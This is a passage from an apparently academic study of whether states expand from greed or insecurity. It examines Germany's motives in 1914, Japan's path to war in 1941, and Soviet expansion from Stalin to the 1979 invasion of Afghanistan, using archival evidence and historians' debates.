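The historian Fritz Fischer gave the best-known account of a greedy Germany in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961). He argued that prosperity, a growing population and propaganda had convinced Germans that their frontiers were too narrow and that the powers around them would never agree to wider ones. In his account, the government decided in early July 1914 to use the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to start a war it already wanted. He saw the crisis as the link between Germany's "world policy" of the 1890s and the annexations its leaders planned that September. In a second book (1969), he argued that Germany's rulers also had a domestic motive, hoping that a successful war would ease social tensions and protect their own position.

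Historians who think Germany planned the war often cite a meeting that Kaiser Wilhelm II called on 8 December 1912, after Britain had warned that it would help France if Germany attacked. In a diary entry, *The “War Council”*, Müller (1912) wrote that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, called war inevitable and wanted it "the sooner, the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, preferred to wait a year and a half, which would have meant until June 1914. MIT OpenCourseWare reports the historian John Röhl's view that Germany had already decided on war in November 1912 and held the meeting to consider postponing it.

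The diary entry by Müller, an admiral who headed the Kaiser's naval cabinet, fits that view poorly. He wrote that the meeting had "almost no results" and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum that would trigger a war and put the blame on Russia or France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not there. Moltke also gave a defensive reason for wanting war soon, saying that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could arm faster.

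Marc Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes for *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the war's origins. Fischer had written that Bethmann responded to the meeting by urging a pro-war policy on the Kaiser and advising him to prepare the nation for war. But in the memorandum Fischer cited, Bethmann called the armed services' proposals unfeasible at first glance and forbade the services to stir up the press. Stephen Schuker, who defends Fischer in the forum, concedes that Fischer overstated this but thinks the difference is slight.

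The domestic motive that Fischer proposed has less support. Bethmann expected a war to bring revolution whether Germany won or lost. The French historian Raymond Poidevin searched the German archives and found no document in which business leaders called for war.

### Copeland's thesis of preventive war

Dale Copeland agrees with Fischer that German leaders wanted a general war in 1914, but thinks they wanted it out of fear. Russia was building up its army with French financial help and would not finish until 1917 or later. On 6 July 1914 Bethmann's secretary, Kurt Riezler, wrote in his diary that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows".

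Germany's war plan made Russian growth more frightening. The army would send most of its troops west and had to defeat France before Russia finished assembling its forces. If, for example, Germany needed six weeks to beat France and Russia needed eight to mobilise fully, Germany would have two weeks to spare. If new railways through Poland cut Russia's time to five weeks, Germany would face two armies at once. The real figures were less certain, but German leaders worried about those railways as well as the number of Russian soldiers.

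In the forum, Copeland and Trachtenberg agree that fear of decline drove Germany's conduct but disagree about what its leaders wanted to happen. Copeland sets out each position as a ranking of five outcomes.

| Germany's preference | According to Copeland | According to Trachtenberg |
|---|---|---|
| First | Continental war with Austria's help | War confined to the Balkans |
| Second | War confined to the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
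| Third | Negotiated peace | No change |
| Fourth | No change | Continental war with Austria's help |
| Fifth | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

In Trachtenberg's account, Germany risked war for a smaller gain and ended up in a war it liked less than peace, whereas in Copeland's it got the war it wanted most, although Britain's entry made that war larger.

Copeland's first piece of evidence is a crisis that did not lead to war. In the winter of 1912–13 Austria and Russia both had mobilised troops on their border, yet Germany held Austria back. Bethmann told the Austrians in February 1913 that it would be a serious error to force a solution when conditions might later be more favourable. On the same day, Moltke wrote that a European war was bound to come, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs". Copeland infers that both men were waiting for Germany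 to finish its military preparations.

Copeland's second piece of evidence is Germany's declaration of war on Russia. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising and threatened only to mobilise in return. It declared war the next day, although it did not plan to attack Russia for weeks. Copeland thinks Bethmann wanted to prevent a last-minute settlement between Russia and Austria. When a report arrived on 1 August that Britain might keep France neutral, the Kaiser was overjoyed. Moltke protested that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

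Other evidence suggests that German leaders dreaded the war. On 30 July Bethmann told Prussian ministers that all the governments, even Russia's, were peaceable, but that control had been lost. Moltke reportedly broke down in tears that night as he predicted a world war. These reactions are compatible with Copeland's thesis, because a leader can dread a war and still prefer it to a worse one in three years. Schuker gives more weight to private diaries, in which officers described beaming faces at the war ministry, than to Bethmann's statement to the ministers, which Bethmann could expect the opposition to hear about.

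Copeland's case depends heavily on Riezler's diary, and historians have argued for decades about whether Riezler rewrote the July entries later. In the entry for 8 July, Riezler quotes Bethmann as saying that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have a chance of splitting its opponents. Copeland reads "still" as proof that a diplomatic victory was only the second choice. One word is weak evidence for that conclusion, even if the entry is authentic.

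### Whether Germany had reason to be afraid

Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the foreign office in Berlin, described the fear of Russia in a letter of 18 July 1914 to Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. He wrote that the Russian government was peace-loving and halfway friendly, but that governments change, and in a few years Russia would have the army, railways and fleet to overwhelm Germany. He said that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany should not shrink from fighting if the occasion arose. Trachtenberg emphasises that Jagow also hoped to keep the war in the Balkans, because Russia was not yet ready to fight.

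Jagow worried about what Russia might want later, as declining powers do in Copeland's theory. Lichnowsky replied that Russia's interests lay in the east and that it had no motive to attack Germany. The banker Max Warburg and the shipping magnate Albert Ballin tried to persuade the Kaiser that Germany was gaining strength every year and could afford to wait. Schuker thinks later economic data support Warburg and Ballin, and he describes the German threat assessment as close to paranoid. But Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, thinks German fears do not look unreasonable.

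Even if Schuker is right, Germany could have been acting for security, since a state's motive depends on the threat its leaders perceive. Bethmann's later account mixes both possibilities. Jarausch (1969) reports in *The Illusion of Limited War* that Bethmann said in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and cited the constant threat of attack. By then he had good reason to present a disastrous decision as defensive.

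Some historians spread responsibility for the war more widely. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark stressed Serbia's part in the crisis and the risks that Russia and France took. Trachtenberg argues that French and Russian leaders also considered whether it was better to fight now than later, and that Russia ordered general mobilisation first, knowing it would lead to war. Schuker answers that French generals had little political influence, and that France, with 41 million people, would hardly have chosen to attack Germany, which was more industrial and had 68 million. Copeland thinks France and Russia prepared for war because they correctly believed that Germany was about to start one.

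The dispute over responsibility for the war has less bearing on Germany's motives than its intensity suggests, because Germany could have been solely responsible and still have been seeking security. A historian who calls Germany greedy needs evidence that it wanted more than security.

### The fleet as a bid for status

The fleet is the best place to look for evidence of Germany's motives. In December 1897 the foreign secretary, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Germany demanded its own place in the sun. Michelle Murray interprets the battleships as part of Germany's claim to be a world power. In her reading, Germans wanted a large navy partly because Britain had one.

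Tirpitz also made a security argument. He wanted a fleet strong enough to deter Britain, because even a victory over it might leave Britain too weak to face other navies. This made some sense for a country with growing overseas trade, but it did not address the danger from armies on Germany's borders. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and fear of the German fleet helped keep Britain on their side. Glaser counts the naval race among arms races that reduced a state's own security. A mistaken search for safety could explain such a policy, but a desire for status explains more easily why Germans kept paying for it.

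Status is a weaker explanation for Germany's decision in 1914. Trachtenberg argues that by then Russia had replaced Britain as the main enemy and that Germany was concentrating on its army. Bethmann still appealed to honour. In November 1912 he told a committee of the Bundesrat, which represented the German states, that Germany could not allow Austria to be humiliated. But he also warned that if it did, Germany might later have to fight with only a weakened Austria beside it. In that warning, Austria's prestige mattered because Germany's safety depended on it.

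The German fleet may have contributed to the war indirectly. If Germany built it to gain status, and Britain moved closer to France and Russia in response, then a greedy motive helped create the encirclement that German leaders feared in July 1914, even if their fear was genuine.

### What the September war aims show

Five weeks after the war began, the chancellor's office drew up a list of demands. *The September Memorandum* (Bethmann Hollweg, 1914) proposed annexing the French iron-ore basin of Briey, taking Liège from Belgium and making the rest of Belgium a vassal state. France would pay an indemnity large enough to keep it from spending much on arms for 18 to 20 years. Germany would lead a customs association stretching from France to Poland, though its members would appear to be equal. The memorandum left a central African empire and Germany's aims toward Russia for later.

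Fischer took the September Programme of 1914 as strong evidence of Germany's aims in going to war. The date weakens his argument, because Bethmann's staff wrote it during the Battle of the Marne, when a French collapse seemed possible. According to 1914-1918-online, recent research often treats it as a loose collection of demands from various groups rather than a coherent plan, though all those groups wanted German hegemony on the continent. Trachtenberg cites work that rejects Fischer's claim that a central European bloc was an important aim of German policy before the war.

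Some of the demands could have come from a state that wanted only security. The blog Weapons and Warfare quotes the programme's stated purpose as security "in west and east for all imaginable time". No moderate peace could achieve that, so a government that took the phrase literally would have to keep its neighbours weak permanently, much as Mearsheimer would expect. The indemnity fits this purpose, as do the Belgian ports, which Germany could have used against Britain.

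Bethmann left the soldiers to judge whether Germany needed the Channel coast, but he wanted the Briey ore basin "in all events" because German industry needed iron. Iron is also used to make guns, so this reason was not purely commercial. But together with the trade treaty that would have made France an export market, the demand for Briey is good evidence that by September the German government valued expansion for more than safety, meaning that *g* in the earlier example was above zero.

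The programme is better evidence of what Germany would take when it expected victory than of why it fought. A government that would not start a war for a neighbour's iron may still take the iron once its army occupies the land. The programme therefore does not show that *g* alone was large enough to make Germany attack in July. The private records from July contain much more about Russia's growth than about land Germany hoped to gain.

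### Japan's expansion from 1931

By 1931 Japan already ruled Taiwan and Korea. After its war with Russia in 1904–05, it had also gained economic concessions in Manchuria and the right to station troops there to guard them, according to CNA, an American research organisation. In September 1931 officers of this garrison blew up a section of Japanese-owned railway, blamed the Chinese and overran Manchuria without the approval of the cabinet in Tokyo. A clash near Beijing in July 1937 grew into a full-scale war with China. Japan moved into northern Indochina in 1940 and southern Indochina in July 1941, and that December it attacked American, British and Dutch territories across the Pacific and Southeast Asia.

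The greedy reading starts with what the Japanese army wanted before Japan's oil was cut off. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, writes that the army traditionally wanted to make Japan the unchallenged leader of Asia. The army's programme, which became government policy in 1936, called for expansion into Southeast Asia and a firm position on the continent, a phrase Morton treats as a euphemism for conquering China. On 2 July 1941, in *Japanese Imperial Policy*, Japan's leaders resolved to create a Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere "no matter what international developments take place", more than three weeks before the United States froze Japan's assets.

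The same programme is evidence for the security reading, because it was meant to get the bases and raw materials that would make Japan self-sufficient. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* traces this aim to the First World War. Japanese staff officers in Europe reported that future wars would be long and that countries unable to supply themselves would lose. Colonel Ugaki Kazunari concluded that Japan could no longer rely on building its own warships and guns and also needed secure access to iron ore. The army ministry then had Colonel Koiso Kuniaki study the problem, and he toured northern and central China as well as Japan.

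These officers considered trade a poor substitute for control, because an enemy could stop it in wartime. This is an extreme form of Jervis's argument about supplies. The officers wanted Japan to be self-sufficient and favoured seizing Manchuria, which had coal, iron and farmland.

The policy made Japan more dependent, at least at first. The war in China used up oil, and Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. On 29 July 1941, officials admitted in the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* that self-sufficiency had so far proved impossible and that Japan's attempt to build a new order in East Asia had hindered its negotiations for oil from the Dutch East Indies. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, a study of Japanese war planning, Japan had earlier hoped to get this oil peacefully and had made no formal plan for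 war with Britain.

### Equality refused

Japan's leaders had real grievances about status. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked for a statement of racial equality in the Covenant of the League of Nations. Australia and other opponents feared it would weaken their restrictions on immigration. A majority of the commission voted for it, but Woodrow Wilson, the chair, ruled that it needed unanimous support. In 1924 the United States passed a law that barred almost all Japanese immigrants.

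The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships and other capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the lower number as a mark of inferiority. In the 1930s Japan demanded parity, and it left the London naval conference in 1936 when Britain and the United States refused.

These numbers also mattered for defence. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength because they thought an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times as large as the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, just under that threshold. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times as large. Planners who cared only about safety could therefore have objected to the treaty. The later demand for full parity is better evidence that Japan wanted status, though parity would also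 have made its navy safer.

The racial equality clause had no military use, so it is the clearest evidence that Japan wanted status for its own sake, but it is much weaker evidence that this wish caused conquest. Ward's theory implies that refusals like this one turned a moderate state against the international order. The refusals did give Japanese hard-liners an argument, but army officers had already concluded during the First World War, before the powers rejected the clause, that Japan needed Chinese resources. In 1941, Japan's leaders did not include recognition of equality in their minimum demands to the United States and Britain.

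### Oil and the decision for war

On 26 July 1941 President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States in response to Japan's move into southern Indochina. Britain and the Dutch did the same, so Japan could no longer pay for oil and other war materials from any of the three. Japan's Cabinet Planning Board estimated how soon the country would have to produce or obtain more of each material if it went to war. Its figures left out supplies the armed forces already held.

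| Material | How long stocks would last |
|---|---|
| Light oil | About 10 days |
| Heavy oil | About 1½ months |
| Nickel | About 2 months |
| Ordinary petrol | About 2½ months |
| Aviation petrol | 1 to 5 months |
| Manganese ore | About 4 months |

The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Nagano Osami, told the emperor that the navy's own reserves would last for a year and a half of war. Morton reports that Nagano doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time, and that he at first advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and settling with the United States.

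Speakers at the imperial conference of early September 1941 warned that Japan was running out of time. Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki*, said that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July however strictly the government rationed civilians. Nagano (1941), in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, said that by the second half of 1942 the United States would be so well prepared that Japan would struggle to oppose it. But he also said that Japan had no means of conquering the enemy or breaking its will to fight.

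By its planners' own estimates, Japan had little margin for error. Suzuki expected Japan to take the key southern positions in three or four months, obtain some oil and metals after about six months, and make full use of the region's resources after two years. The navy's reserves would last only eighteen months, so Japan would depend on partial deliveries for at least half a year. Meanwhile, he expected national production to fall by about half. Japan made some 6.5 million tons of steel in 1941, about a thirteenth of American output.

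In late October 1941, Japan's military and civilian leaders considered waiting until March 1942 to attack. *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), the record of their discussions, shows that they thought the delay would help Japan diplomatically, because Germany would have further weakened Britain and the Soviet Union by then. But the British and Americans were adding about 4,000 soldiers a month in the Philippines and Malaya and building eleven air bases there. The supreme command judged that an offensive would be impossible by March, and the leaders concluded that Japan should attack by early December.

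Japanese leaders also suspected the Americans of prolonging the talks until their forces were ready. They were partly right. In November, American military leaders supported a temporary agreement, and General Leonard Gerow argued that even a short peace would let the United States complete its defences in the Philippines. The case therefore closely resembles the model of preventive war.

Copeland's 2000 theory fits Japan less well than Germany because it predicts that the attacker will be a leading power with a good chance of winning. Japan's position was strong only temporarily. Morton says its navy was more powerful in 1940 than the American and British Pacific fleets combined. In a 2015 book, Copeland put more weight on trade, arguing that a state dependent on imports becomes more likely to attack when it expects to lose them. This describes Japan after July 1941 very well. If he is right,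 the embargo, which the Americans meant partly as a warning, gave Japan a stronger motive for war.

### Whether needing China differs from greed

Japan could have tried to get its oil back by making concessions. On 24 July Roosevelt had offered to guarantee Japan equal access to Indochina's raw materials and food if Japan accepted Indochina's neutrality. The next day Japanese troops entered southern Indochina. The offer was the closest any government came to the guarantee Jervis had in mind, but it covered neither oil nor China, and Japan could not be sure it would last.

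China was the main obstacle to an agreement between Japan and the United States. In *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan's first minimum demand was that Britain and America not interfere with its settlement of the war there. The United States insisted that Japan withdraw. On 12 October Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro met his senior ministers. According to JACAR, the Japanese archive of Asian historical records, the foreign minister thought an agreement was still possible, but General Tojo Hideki, the war minister, strongly opposed a withdrawal from China. Two days later Tojo told the cabinet that giving way would throw away the gains of the war, endanger Manchuria and weaken Japan's hold on Korea. Konoe resigned, and Tojo succeeded him.

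Tojo applied the logic of the moving frontier to withdrawal, arguing that giving up one conquest would endanger the earlier ones. Japan had taken Manchuria partly to protect itself, had gone into China partly to protect Manchuria, and now risked war with the United States to stay in China. Each step protected something, but what Japan sought to protect had grown to include everything it had conquered.

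Chinese civilians would have noticed no difference between expansion driven by insecurity and expansion driven by greed, but the difference could have mattered earlier to foreign governments. If Japanese leaders wanted China's resources only because they feared a blockade, reliable access to trade might have strengthened the people in Tokyo who preferred to buy oil. The tariffs and other trade barriers of the 1930s weakened them. If Japanese leaders wanted to rule Asia for its own sake, they would have bought the oil and kept expanding.

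By October 1941 the distinction mattered less in practice. Withdrawing from China would have ended the war that was draining Japan's oil and might have ended the embargo, so a leader who wanted only safety had strong reasons to consider it, as Konoe did. Tojo could reply that the Americans might impose another embargo later, when Japan was weaker and had lost its Chinese resources. This commitment problem could have stopped even a security seeker from accepting the American terms. But Tojo also wanted to keep what Japan had gained in four years of fighting, which renewed trade could not replace.

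Barnhart doubts that either oil or American pressure was decisive. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary, he concluded that the bitter rivalry between the army and navy did far more to drive Japan into the war. The two services had competed for scarce materials for years. The army would not give up China, and the navy had claimed its share of steel and money to prepare for war with the United States, so its leaders could hardly admit that they could not fight one. The Japan Times' *Papers that pushed for Pacific War revisited* (2013) describes a 16-page manuscript on Japan's logistical strengths that Suzuki read to the emperor and national leaders on 5 November, at the conference that confirmed the decision to go to war if diplomacy failed.

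## Soviet expansion from 1939 to 1979

Historians could read German and Japanese government records soon after those countries' defeat in 1945, but the Soviet government kept most of its own closed until it collapsed in 1991. In *The New Cold War History*, Gaddis (1998) recalled that until the end of the 1980s scholars could establish the motives of only some of the major actors. When Russian archives began releasing Politburo minutes, telegrams and private memoranda, scholars could check decades of confident claims about Soviet aims against what Soviet leaders had told one another.

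The record is still incomplete. Donadio's *The closing of the Russian archives* described how access shrank again after a golden age in the early 1990s. In *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR*, Kramer (2025) wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the crackdown at home cut off Western scholars' archival trips and drove many leading Russian historians into exile. But Gaddis, in a review excerpted by Bunk, noted that many documents came out in the decade before 2024, including Soviet leaders' personal papers.

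### Four accounts of Soviet motives

The historian Melvyn Leffler (1996), in *Inside Enemy Archives*, argued that Soviet leaders acted mainly from insecurity. Germany had just killed some 20 million Soviet soldiers and civilians, and the United States had come out of the Second World War richer and with the atomic bomb. In his account, Soviet leaders cared most about protecting their borders and staying in power, and communist ideology made other states look more threatening to them but did not give them a plan of conquest.

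John Lewis Gaddis put much more weight on Stalin in *We Now Know* (1997). According to American Diplomacy's *Review of We Now Know* (1999), Gaddis argued that the superpowers would have been rivals anyway, but that the rivalry took the form it did mainly because Stalin equated security with territory and considered conciliation a weakness. He also blamed communist ideology and authoritarian government.

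In *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War*, Zubok and Pleshakov (1997) argue that Stalin had a "dual dream" of communist revolution and global empire, but they think he pursued it cautiously because the war had devastated his country. Leffler could therefore draw on their research for his argument.

In *To Run the World* (2024), the most recent of the four accounts, Sergey Radchenko argues that Soviet leaders wanted other powers, above all the United States, to recognise their country's greatness. According to The Moscow Times' *Sergey Radchenko's To Run the World Shortlisted for Pushkin House Book Prize* (2025), he thinks Stalin was at first willing to give up some chances to expand in return for a stable order that accepted Soviet power as legitimate.

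In Glaser's terms, the Soviet Union that Leffler describes is mostly a security seeker, while the one Radchenko describes is greedy, because in his account Soviet leaders wanted legitimacy for its own sake. Gaddis's Stalin is harder to classify, because a ruler who felt safe only on land he controlled could be seeking security and still want to expand almost without limit.

### The gains of 1939–40

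In August 1939 the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany secretly agreed to divide Eastern Europe between them. Over the next year Stalin took eastern Poland, part of Finland, the three Baltic states, and Bessarabia and northern Bukovina from Romania. Soviet governments denied until 1989 that the secret agreement existed.

Most of the land Stalin annexed in 1939 and 1940 had belonged to the Russian Empire before the First World War, so he could have wanted it as a buffer against Germany or to recover lost territory. The Baltic states show how hard it is to separate these motives. In autumn 1939 Stalin demanded military bases there but left the governments in place. He occupied and annexed all three countries the following summer, just as France was falling. Germany had become much more dangerous, so a security seeker had reason to tighten control. But a greedy state would also have seen an opportunity,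 because Britain and France could no longer object.

Northern Bukovina is better evidence of greed. Russia had never owned it, and the agreement with Germany did not mention it. In its ultimatum to Romania, the Soviet Union called the territory compensation for Romania's 22 years of rule in Bessarabia.

Stalin also wanted other governments to accept these gains. In December 1941, with German troops still close to Moscow, he pressed the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, to recognise the Soviet frontiers of that June. His request fits Radchenko's account, though a recognised border is also easier to defend at a peace conference.

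### Control of Eastern Europe

The Red Army reached Poland, Romania and Hungary in 1944 as it drove the Germans back. Leffler reports that historians have found no concrete plans from that time to turn these countries into communist dictatorships. In 1947 Hungarian communists asked the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, what Moscow intended for Hungary, but could not find out. Three senior Soviet diplomats who wrote memoranda in 1944 and 1945 expected the wartime alliance to continue and the great powers to divide the world into spheres of influence. They assumed the Western allies would not accept communist governments throughout the Soviet sphere. The historian who found the memoranda believes Stalin agreed with them, but he has no document to prove it.

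Soviet control of Eastern Europe deepened after Germany's defeat. By the end of 1948, communists had crushed the opposition in Poland and Hungary and seized power in Czechoslovakia. If fear of Germany had been the only reason for Soviet control, that control should have loosened once Germany was defeated.

Leffler answers that Stalin did not think the danger had passed. Germany had rebuilt its power in less than a generation after the First World War, and in July 1945 Stalin told Chinese diplomats that Japan would recover in 20 or 30 years. The timing of the Soviet crackdown in Eastern Europe also gives Leffler some support. In June 1947 the United States offered Europe economic aid through the Marshall Plan. Stalin and Molotov were interested at first, but soon decided that the Americans meant to lure away the Soviet Union's neighbours and rebuild Germany. Moscow then suppressed dissent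 in Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, and encouraged the coup in Czechoslovakia.

Repression in Poland began before the Marshall Plan, so the plan cannot be the whole explanation. The government that Moscow installed was already arresting, deporting and killing opponents in 1944. When the campaign backfired, the government reversed course and formed a coalition with the Peasant Party. The party's leader thought Stalin might accept him if he respected Soviet security needs. After the party won wide support in late 1945 and early 1946, the communists turned on it. Leffler attributes much of this to local communists, but they needed Soviet police and troops to win.

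Stalin controlled Finland much less deeply than Poland, although Finland had fought alongside Germany and had a long border with the Soviet Union. He took territory, reparations and a naval base, and in 1948 a treaty under which Finland would resist any German attack through its territory, but he left its elected government in office. If that was enough for safety in the north, his deeper control of Poland needs a further explanation. Part of it may be geography, since invaders had repeatedly crossed Poland to reach Russia. Another possible explanation comes from the historian Norman Naimark, who concluded that Soviet officers in the Soviet zone of Germany imposed their own system because they knew no other way to organise a society.

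Soviet leaders eventually felt they had to protect the buffer. After Stalin died in 1953, the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, proposed giving up communist East Germany in exchange for a united, neutral Germany. His rivals had him arrested and executed, partly because they feared what a united Germany might do. Soviet troops put down an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968.

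By the 1970s the Soviet Union could deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, so it needed Eastern Europe less as a buffer. Yet its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, badly wanted the West to accept Soviet rule there. *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower* (Pomar, Stoner and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of Radchenko's book, notes that this made the Helsinki Accords of 1975 a priority for him, even though they included human rights commitments. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe until Gorbachev gave it up.

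### Where Stalin stopped

Soviet and British troops occupied Iran in 1941 to secure a supply route, and both governments promised to withdraw them within six months of the war's end. In mid-1945 Soviet leaders secretly ordered oil exploration in northern Iran and the organisation of a separatist movement in Iranian Azerbaijan. Soviet troops stayed past the March 1946 deadline. They left in May, after American pressure, a complaint to the United Nations and an Iranian promise of an oil concession. Iran's parliament later rejected the concession.

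Stalin explained the withdrawal in a letter that month to the leader of the Azerbaijani separatists. If Soviet troops stayed in Iran, he wrote, Britain and the United States could justify keeping theirs in countries such as Egypt and China. He had encouraged the separatists, but he abandoned them when supporting them hurt Soviet interests elsewhere.

Stalin also demanded territory in eastern Turkey and bases on the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. Control of the Straits would have helped keep hostile navies out of the Black Sea, but the territorial claim is harder to explain as defensive. In the discussion by Pomar and colleagues, the historian Onur İşçi agrees with Radchenko that the demands were a great blunder, because they frightened Turkey into joining NATO.

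| Place | Resistance | Stalin's response |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1945 | Britain and the United States refused him a colony | Gave up the claim |
| Iran, 1946 | American pressure and a complaint to the UN | Withdrew his troops |
| Turkey, 1945–46 | Turkey refused, with American support | Stopped pressing his demands |
| Yugoslavia, 1948 | Its communist leader, Tito, defied him | Tried to isolate and overthrow Tito but did not invade |
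| Berlin, 1948–49 | Western aircraft supplied the blockaded city | Lifted the blockade |
| Poland, 1944–48 | Armed partisans and a popular opposition party | Helped the communists crush both |

These retreats are strong evidence that Stalin was not what Schweller calls a wolf, willing to take any risk to expand. They are weaker evidence that he sought only security, because a greedy state also stops when it expects to lose more than it gains. His refusal to give up Poland may be more informative. He sacrificed a lot to control Poland, which lay on his most dangerous border, and little for distant gains, which suggests that security was much of the reason he valued expansion.

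The request for Libya suggests that security did not account for all Soviet expansion. A colony in North Africa would have done little to protect the Soviet homeland. According to Inside Story, Stalin wanted one so that the Soviets could show they were better imperialists than the others. Still, asking for a colony at a conference risked little, so the request is poor evidence of how much he would have sacrificed for one.

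### Approval of the Korean War

*Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (2018) counts 48 requests by the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, for permission to attack the South, all of which Stalin had turned down by the end of December 1949. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Stalin refused for practical reasons, because the North's army was not strong enough to win quickly and a long war would give the Americans time to intervene. Many historians once thought Stalin ordered the invasion of June 1950 to test American resolve, but the archives do not support that account.

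In January 1950 Stalin changed his mind and told his ambassador that he was ready to help Kim, but that the attack must be organised to avoid "too great a risk" (*Telegram from Stalin to Shtykov*, 1950). In the same telegram he asked for at least 25,000 tons of Korean lead a year. According to American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead*, when Kim visited Moscow in April, Stalin told him that the international situation had improved, first of all because the communists had won in China. Stalin still made his approval depend on China's. A cable from Beijing in the Wilson Center Digital Archive reports that Kim was to discuss the question with Mao Zedong in person.

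South Korea had not become more threatening in the meantime, and American combat troops had left in mid-1949. Stalin's stated reasons were about the risks of an invasion, so his change of mind looks more like opportunism than fear. He may also have valued a united communist Korea as protection against a revived Japan. His reasons for thinking the attack had become possible are better documented than his reasons for wanting it.

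Historians have proposed several motives for Stalin's approval of North Korea's invasion of the South. One is that he feared losing Soviet privileges in China and the leadership of world communism to Mao. *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, by Donggil Kim and Stueck, assesses a letter that Stalin wrote to the Czechoslovak president in August 1950. Kim infers from it that Stalin approved the invasion to entangle the Americans in Asia. But the United States had already intervened by August, so Stalin had reason to present a miscalculation as a plan. His caution in 1949 and his telegram of January 1950 fit better with the view that he expected a quick victory.

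### The decision to invade Afghanistan

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978 in a coup that surprised the Soviet ambassador. Their land policies and executions caused widespread revolt, and in March 1979 much of an army division in the city of Herat joined the rebels. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest ruling body, met on three consecutive days to discuss what to do.

On the first day of the discussions, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said that "under no circumstances may we lose Afghanistan", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (1979). He warned that losing it would sharply set back Soviet foreign policy. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, agreed that they must not lose Afghanistan, even if the world called the Soviet Union an aggressor. The defence minister had prepared two plans for sending troops.

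By the second day the mood had changed. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had telephoned the Afghan leader, Nur Mohammad Taraki, who admitted that almost nobody supported his government. Taraki wanted Soviet tank crews from Tajikistan to come in Afghan uniforms, but Kosygin told him that the world would find out at once. Andropov now argued that only Soviet bayonets could keep the government in power, and that using them was unacceptable.

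Gromyko warned that an invasion would jeopardise détente, an arms control treaty, a summit with President Jimmy Carter and a visit by the French president. He argued that the Soviet Union would gain little, because Afghanistan had a backward economy and little weight in the world. The Politburo had at first considered Afghanistan too important to Soviet standing to lose, but it decided that an invasion would damage that standing too much. It sent weapons and grain but no troops.

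Two events in the autumn of 1979 changed Moscow's calculation. Hafizullah Amin, who had overthrown Taraki in September, had Taraki killed in October, weeks after Brezhnev had publicly embraced Taraki in Moscow. Later that month Amin met alone with an American diplomat for forty minutes. The National Security Archive concludes from Soviet documents that Moscow mainly feared Amin would switch his allegiance to the United States.

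In early December, Andropov (1979) warned in *Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev* of a threat to "our positions in Afghanistan" and to the gains of the 1978 revolution. He listed Amin's promises to tribal leaders to adopt a policy of neutrality among the alarming signs. Afghanistan had been non-communist and officially neutral for decades, and Gromyko had said that the two countries had lived in peace for 60 years. A neutral neighbour had once been safe enough, but after a year and a half of communist rule in Kabul, Andropov treated a return to neutrality as a loss.

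On 8 December, Andropov and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, described more dramatic military dangers to Brezhnev. According to *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU* (1995), they warned that American missiles in Afghanistan could threaten the Soviet space centre at Baikonur, that Pakistan and Iraq might build nuclear weapons with Afghan uranium, and that the CIA wanted to create a new Ottoman empire that would include Soviet republics. They were trying to win an argument, so they may not have believed all of this. A general just back from Kabul told Ustinov that the intelligence services had exaggerated the crisis. The chief of the general staff called the plan reckless, and Ustinov told him to carry out his orders.

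The Soviet Union also had less to lose by invading. The superpowers had signed their arms treaty in June, but the US Senate had not approved it, and Gromyko had given up on relations with Washington. In the earlier condition for taking a province, Amin had raised *s*, and the decline of détente had lowered *c*. On 12 December the Politburo approved a handwritten resolution on "the situation in A". The text in Bukovsky Archive's *Situation in “A* (2016) refers only to "measures", so on its own it shows almost nothing about motive. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in force on 25 December and killed Amin two days later.

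### What the archives changed

The archival evidence is strongest against the claim that Moscow had a master plan for world conquest. Leffler cites the historian David Holloway, who studied the records of Stalin's military thinking and found no sign that Stalin meant to attack Western Europe unless a major war broke out. Soviet military plans for 1946 and 1947 assumed a Western attack and an initial Soviet retreat. The National Security Archive found that the documents also contradict Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who had attributed the invasion of Afghanistan to an old Russian dream of reaching the Indian Ocean.

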